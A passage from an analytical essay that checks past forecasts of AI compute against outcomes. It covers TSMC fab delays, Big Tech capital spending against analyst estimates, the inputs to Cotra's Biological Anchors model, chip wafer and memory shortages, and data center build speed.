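Experience may explain some of the recovery. The first Arizona fab took about two years to go from the arrival of its first machines to high-volume production. If the current plan holds, the second will take between 7 and 14 months. TSMC now has trained workers in Arizona, and its first fab there produces a similar proportion of working chips to its fabs in Taiwan. But the second fab hasn't started production, so the shorter time is still TSMC's own forecast.

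Experience hasn't shortened every stage. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, machines arrived 20 months after construction began. TSMC broke ground on the third in April 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and expects the first machines to arrive in September 2027, 29 months later.

One reason Taiwan still builds fabs faster than the United States is that skilled builders are scarce in America. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the United States had not built large-scale fabs for more than 20 years. VerWey counts 22 new American fabs in the 2010s, but none could make 100,000 wafers a month. Taiwanese contractors can move from one large fab to the next and have specialized suppliers nearby.

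Governments can also save chipmakers time. Singapore offers them industrial sites that already have roads and power. American regulators once gave Intel a flexible air permit for a fab in Oregon, which let the company make 150–200 changes to its equipment and processes without applying for each one. VerWey cites an estimate that the permit saved hundreds of business days.

Strong demand is another reason to build faster. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that the schedule for TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona would depend on the market. The company broke ground on its fifth fab there on December 4 but hasn't announced a production date.

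The quickest way to make more advanced chips may be to increase output at existing fabs. TSMC has been converting machines from an older process to a newer one and getting more wafers from its fabs. It is relying mainly on higher productivity for extra supply in 2026 and 2027. This is one reason why the world's AI computing capacity could keep growing quickly while new fabs were late, and why forecasts of fab openings are a poor substitute for forecasts of chip production.

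## Data centers, chip supply and spending

While new fabs were running late, the companies that buy AI chips, led by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent far more than Wall Street expected. Banks regularly estimate these four companies' capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, so there are dated forecasts to check.

### Wall Street's estimates

The table shows how estimates of the four companies' 2026 spending rose over two years. The September 2024 figure comes from Kindig (2026), *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, the August 2025 figure from Morningstar (2025), and the next two from Goldman Sachs (2025), *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*. The last three figures are totals of the companies' own plans, from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

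| Date | Expected spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | $284 billion |
| August 2025 | $402 billion |
| October 2025 | $465 billion |
| December 2025 | $527 billion |
| January 2026 | over $640 billion |
| July 2026 | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | $720–740 billion |

The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so a total of about $730 billion looks likely. Chang (2026) reports that this total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

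The September 2024 estimate was too low by a factor of about 2.6, but analysts made it more than two years before the end of 2026. Estimates from around the start of each year are a fairer test. Kindig gives early estimates of about $200 billion for 2024 and $280 billion for 2025, and the companies spent just over $250 billion and $410 billion. Actual spending was therefore about 25% above the estimate in 2024 and 46% above it in 2025. On current plans it will be about 39% above the December estimate in 2026. All three are large underestimates, but the error hasn't grown every year. (Some estimates also include Oracle, which would add less than a tenth to the total for 2026.)

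Analysts kept expecting spending growth to slow. In the third quarter of 2025, spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, and according to Goldman Sachs, analysts expected growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. Growth was instead 84% in the third quarter of 2026. Their caution was reasonable when they were forecasting 2024, because spending by the large cloud companies had fallen slightly between 2022 and 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It was harder to justify after they had made the same mistake twice.

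Goldman Sachs came much closer by comparing AI with earlier investment booms, such as telecoms in the late 1990s. In December 2025 it calculated that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of $727 billion, which is almost exactly what the companies now plan. The bank gave this as an upper figure, not its central forecast, so it deserves only partial credit.

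Analysts may underestimate these companies even in calmer times. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) describes an analysis of five companies, including Oracle. Analysts had raised their estimates for 2027 by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with an average of 33% over the past decade. But the five are in the analysis because they became the biggest spenders, and early estimates for companies that turn out to grow quickly will usually look too low. The 33% is therefore weak evidence that analysts habitually estimate too low, although this selection effect can't explain a figure as large as 183%.

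Higher spending doesn't always buy more computers. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Kindig reports that the extra $20 billion was to cover the rising cost of memory. That amount was more than a fifth of the increase in the four companies' combined plans since January. Analysts underestimated both the price of equipment and how much of it companies would buy.

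### Checking Cotra's inputs

Cotra had forecast much of this spending in 2020. Her Biological Anchors model relies on an estimate of the computation needed to train AGI, which most early critics attacked. One of her guesses, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was the amount of computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years.

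These guesses matter less than their strangeness suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. The estimated compute gap between GPT-3 and AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude. At Cotra's forecast growth rate, getting the compute requirement wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years.

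Errors in the growth rate matter much more. Cotra's rate combined three inputs: how much companies would spend on training, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly training methods would become more efficient. According to the review of her model, her forecasts of spending and computing per dollar were close. She left out a smaller factor, the increasing length of training runs.

Dividing her total growth rate of 3.6 by the 1.3 she expected from better methods leaves about 2.8 for computing power. The table shows the results of replacing her figures with the observed ones, using twelve orders of magnitude and steady growth throughout.

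| Inputs | Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth from better methods | Combined | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Correct computing power only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Correct methods only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Correct both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Both estimates were too low, but correcting the one for methods removes nine of the ten years. Computing power alone grew as fast as Cotra had expected computing power and methods to grow together. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which covers only leading language models, puts growth in training computation at about fivefold a year since 2020. That rate would make her error on computing power larger.

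Cotra based her figure for methods mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30% because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards AGI. Later research suggested the opposite, that methods improve faster on the hardest tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains. The study itself was also a problem, because even the unadjusted 68% would have given an answer of about 18 years.

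She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that she had researched the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects.

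One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If so, a higher figure for methods would only have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose, because almost no other studies of efficiency existed. The commenter then pointed out that she had room elsewhere, since she later moved her date earlier by changing several other parts of the model. Nobody can settle this from the published model, so replacing one number afterwards may make the forecast look closer to the truth than it could have been at the time.

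Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario expected less spending than Cotra did, so it underestimated spending by more, even though he expected AI to advance faster.

### A forecast that computing growth would have to slow

Other researchers expected computing growth to run into limits. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the computation used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, asked how long that growth could last.

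One projection assumed that the computing used to train the largest AI models would keep doubling every 3.4 months. At Google's cloud prices, training the largest model would cost $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and by June 2026 more than the US economy produces in a year. Halving the price of computing would delay these costs by only 3.4 months.

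Lohn and Musser's projection for chips was similar. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the projected date would be only a year later. They also described an engineering problem. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to exchange results, and at some point the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another.

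"AI and Compute", a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the trend of training computation doubling every 3.4 months would break within two or three years, and certainly well before 2026. It did break. Training computation has instead grown about fivefold a year, which amounts to about 3,000-fold over five years, compared with about 200,000-fold on the old trend. The trend may never have been that steep, because Epoch AI found in 2022 that training computation had been doubling about every six months since the start of the deep-learning era.

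Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage," and advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals. They were right about the limit but underestimated how much growth was possible below it, since fivefold growth every year is still a massive increase. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. That may still be true, but Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a single data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion.

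### How AI computing outgrew the fabs

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, far faster than any country builds chip factories. By January 2026 the world's AI chips equaled more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, which researchers use as a unit of computing power (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

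Much of the explanation is that AI chips at first used only a small share of a large industry's output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of those products, without waiting for a new factory.

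Suppose AI chips take 5% of the world's advanced wafers, their share doubles every year, nobody builds a new fab, and better designs get 40% more computing out of each wafer every year.

| Year | AI's share of wafers | AI computing made that year (start = 1) | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.8× |
| 2 | 20% | 7.8 | 2.8× |
| 3 | 40% | 22 | 2.8× |
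| 4 | 80% | 61 | 2.8× |
| 5 | 100% | 108 | 1.75× |
| 6 | 100% | 151 | 1.4× |

In three years, AI's share reaches 40% and its annual supply of computing grows 22-fold, using only existing fabs. A forecaster who looked only at fab construction would have predicted almost no growth. But extending the trend from the first four years would give a badly wrong forecast by the sixth, because by then there are no other customers left to outbid.

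The real share of processor wafers didn't double between 2024 and 2025. Another estimate from Epoch AI puts it at about 12% in 2025 alone, so it can't have risen much. More of the growth in those years must have come from better designs and from the other parts of an AI accelerator. TSMC expanded its advanced packaging capacity, which removed what had been the main bottleneck until early 2025. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to high-bandwidth memory.

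The effect of better designs is clearest in Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the number shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

Large-scale diversion of processor wafers to AI seems to have begun in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of output from TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Until recently, N3 made mostly phone and PC chips. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 11%, because they cover only one process and include networking chips and ordinary processors for AI servers. Some of the increase comes from AI chips moving to N3 from an older process, which frees capacity there. TSMC is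 converting some of that capacity to make N3 chips, and it expects to open another N3 fab in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, according to TechSoda.

Phone makers have the most to give up. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of their N3 wafers to AI would be enough for about 100,000 more of Nvidia's newest processors. Moving 25% would be enough for about 700,000. TSMC has reason to allow this, since AI chips sell for more. SemiAnalysis reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 36% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to 58% in 2025, while smartphones fell from 46% to 29%. (Because of the higher prices, its share of wafers would have risen less.)

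If the 86% estimate is right, AI will have few N3 wafers left to take from other products by the end of 2027, and taking all of them would increase its N3 supply by only 16%. Further growth would have to come from newer processes, better designs and new fabs. Fab delays mattered less in 2024 and 2025 than they are likely to in 2028, because AI started with a small share of wafers and could grow by taking more from other products.

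### The memory shortage

AI accelerators already used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, so their designers could not get more by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers could produce more only by making less ordinary memory. According to Chiam and colleagues, high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, and the next generation will need nearly four times as much.

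They calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory this freed would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But at three to one, memory makers could turn the same wafers into only about:

80% ÷ 3 ≈ 27%

Consumer device sales would have to fall by a quarter to raise the supply for AI by about a quarter. A 10% fall, the low end of what Chiam and colleagues expected for 2026, would raise it by roughly 11%.

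This has already raised phone prices, and the market researcher IDC expects phone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026. In the forecast that Android Authority reported in December, shipments of phones under $200 drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost.

This is good evidence that AI companies can quickly take supply from other industries, but that doing so gets harder as they take more. As ordinary memory became scarce, its price rose until it was about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so. Memory makers then had little reason to convert more wafers to high-bandwidth memory unless AI companies paid more again. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, but they would have to wait for those lines to be built. Epoch AI expects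 the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Forecasts of the next bottleneck go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described chip packaging as tight but easing. By July, TSMC's chief executive was saying that a lack of packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

### How fast companies build data centers

A data center is much easier to build than a chip factory. It doesn't need a vibration-free floor, and its owner can switch on each section as it is finished, while a chip factory's owner has to spend a year or more increasing the share of chips that work.

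The best-known example is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. According to xAI, construction was expected to take 24 months but took 122 days, a pace multiplier of about 6. The company saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power. Epoch AI, an outside group that tracks sites through satellite images and permits, estimates that Colossus 1 grew from the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to that of 200,000 by the following February.

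Its successor, Colossus 2, had no computing power in February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October, less than eight months later. Other companies have been slower. Google's site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had no computing power in September 2024 and was due to switch on its first chips in December 2026. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana had none in December 2024 and isn't due to reach full size until 2028. A forecaster who took Colossus as typical would overestimate how quickly most companies build.

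Even so, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Those rates amount to annual growth of about 3.3-fold in computing power and 2.3-fold in electrical power, so computing per watt has grown roughly 43% a year. A forecaster who assumed that computing could grow only as fast as the power supply would have predicted too little computing growth.

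Forecasts of electricity use have held up better. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency forecast that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency would together use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800. In April 2025 it estimated that data centers alone had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. If their use grew at a constant rate between those years, it would be about 546 in 2026. Adding the roughly 160 that the agency had expected cryptocurrency to use brings the total to about 706, which is 12% below the earlier central estimate and suggests that the 2024 forecast was slightly too high. But the newer figures predate the surge in spending in 2026, so the final total could be closer to 800.

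AI's rapid growth raises these totals only slowly because ordinary computing still uses most of the electricity. The AI chips in the January 2026 count needed a little over 10 gigawatts. If they ran constantly for a year, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours, less than a fifth of what data centers were probably using.

### Money committed and computers running

Skeptics object that promised spending doesn't mean the computers are already running, and some of the largest figures in the news do describe promises. At the end of September 2026, Google reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. It had another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that hadn't begun. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Texas and Louisiana starting in 2028 and 2029.

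OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, with a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. Epoch AI lists eight Stargate sites. When it last checked each one, between November 2025 and May 2026, only the site in Abilene, Texas, had any computing power running. The other seven weren't necessarily late, since several had only just begun. But anyone who counted the announced sites as working capacity would have overestimated what existed.

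Companies have also run into delays. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The cut was about 3% of its plan, but a late building can also leave expensive chips unused. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

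Idle chips are a problem for Epoch AI's totals too, because they count chips sold, not chips running. The total computing power of those chips grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year. If every chip waits six months before it is switched on, the share that is running at any moment is:

1 ÷ √2.6 ≈ 62%

With a six-month delay between sale and use, more than a third of the world's AI computing power would be sitting in boxes or unfinished buildings, but the amount running would still grow 2.6-fold a year. Delays slow the growth only if they keep getting longer. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt estimates of how much computing power is running at a given date, but a weaker reason to doubt estimates of how fast it is growing.

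The capacity of individual sites is also evidence that the growth is real. The largest data center with chips running had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Spending, if anything, understates the growth. The four companies' annual spending almost tripled between 2024 and 2026, whereas the computing power of new chips, at 2.5-fold a year, would have grown about sixfold. Cheaper computing and the growing share of the companies' budgets that goes to AI both contribute to the difference.

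### When spending will slow

In the estimates that Vanguard collected, spending by the large cloud companies rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts underestimated spending in 2024, 2025 and 2026 because they expected growth to slow, and they now expect growth to stop almost completely after 2027. Goldman Sachs considers the estimate for 2027 "likely too conservative."

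However, the companies are running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the cash left over after their capital spending fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion, and that in the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft had any left. They can borrow, but lenders will want to see profits. If the four companies' spending kept growing at its 2026 rate of about 78% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Like the trend that Lohn and Musser studied, this growth cannot continue, but an analyst who correctly predicts that it will end can still get the year wrong.
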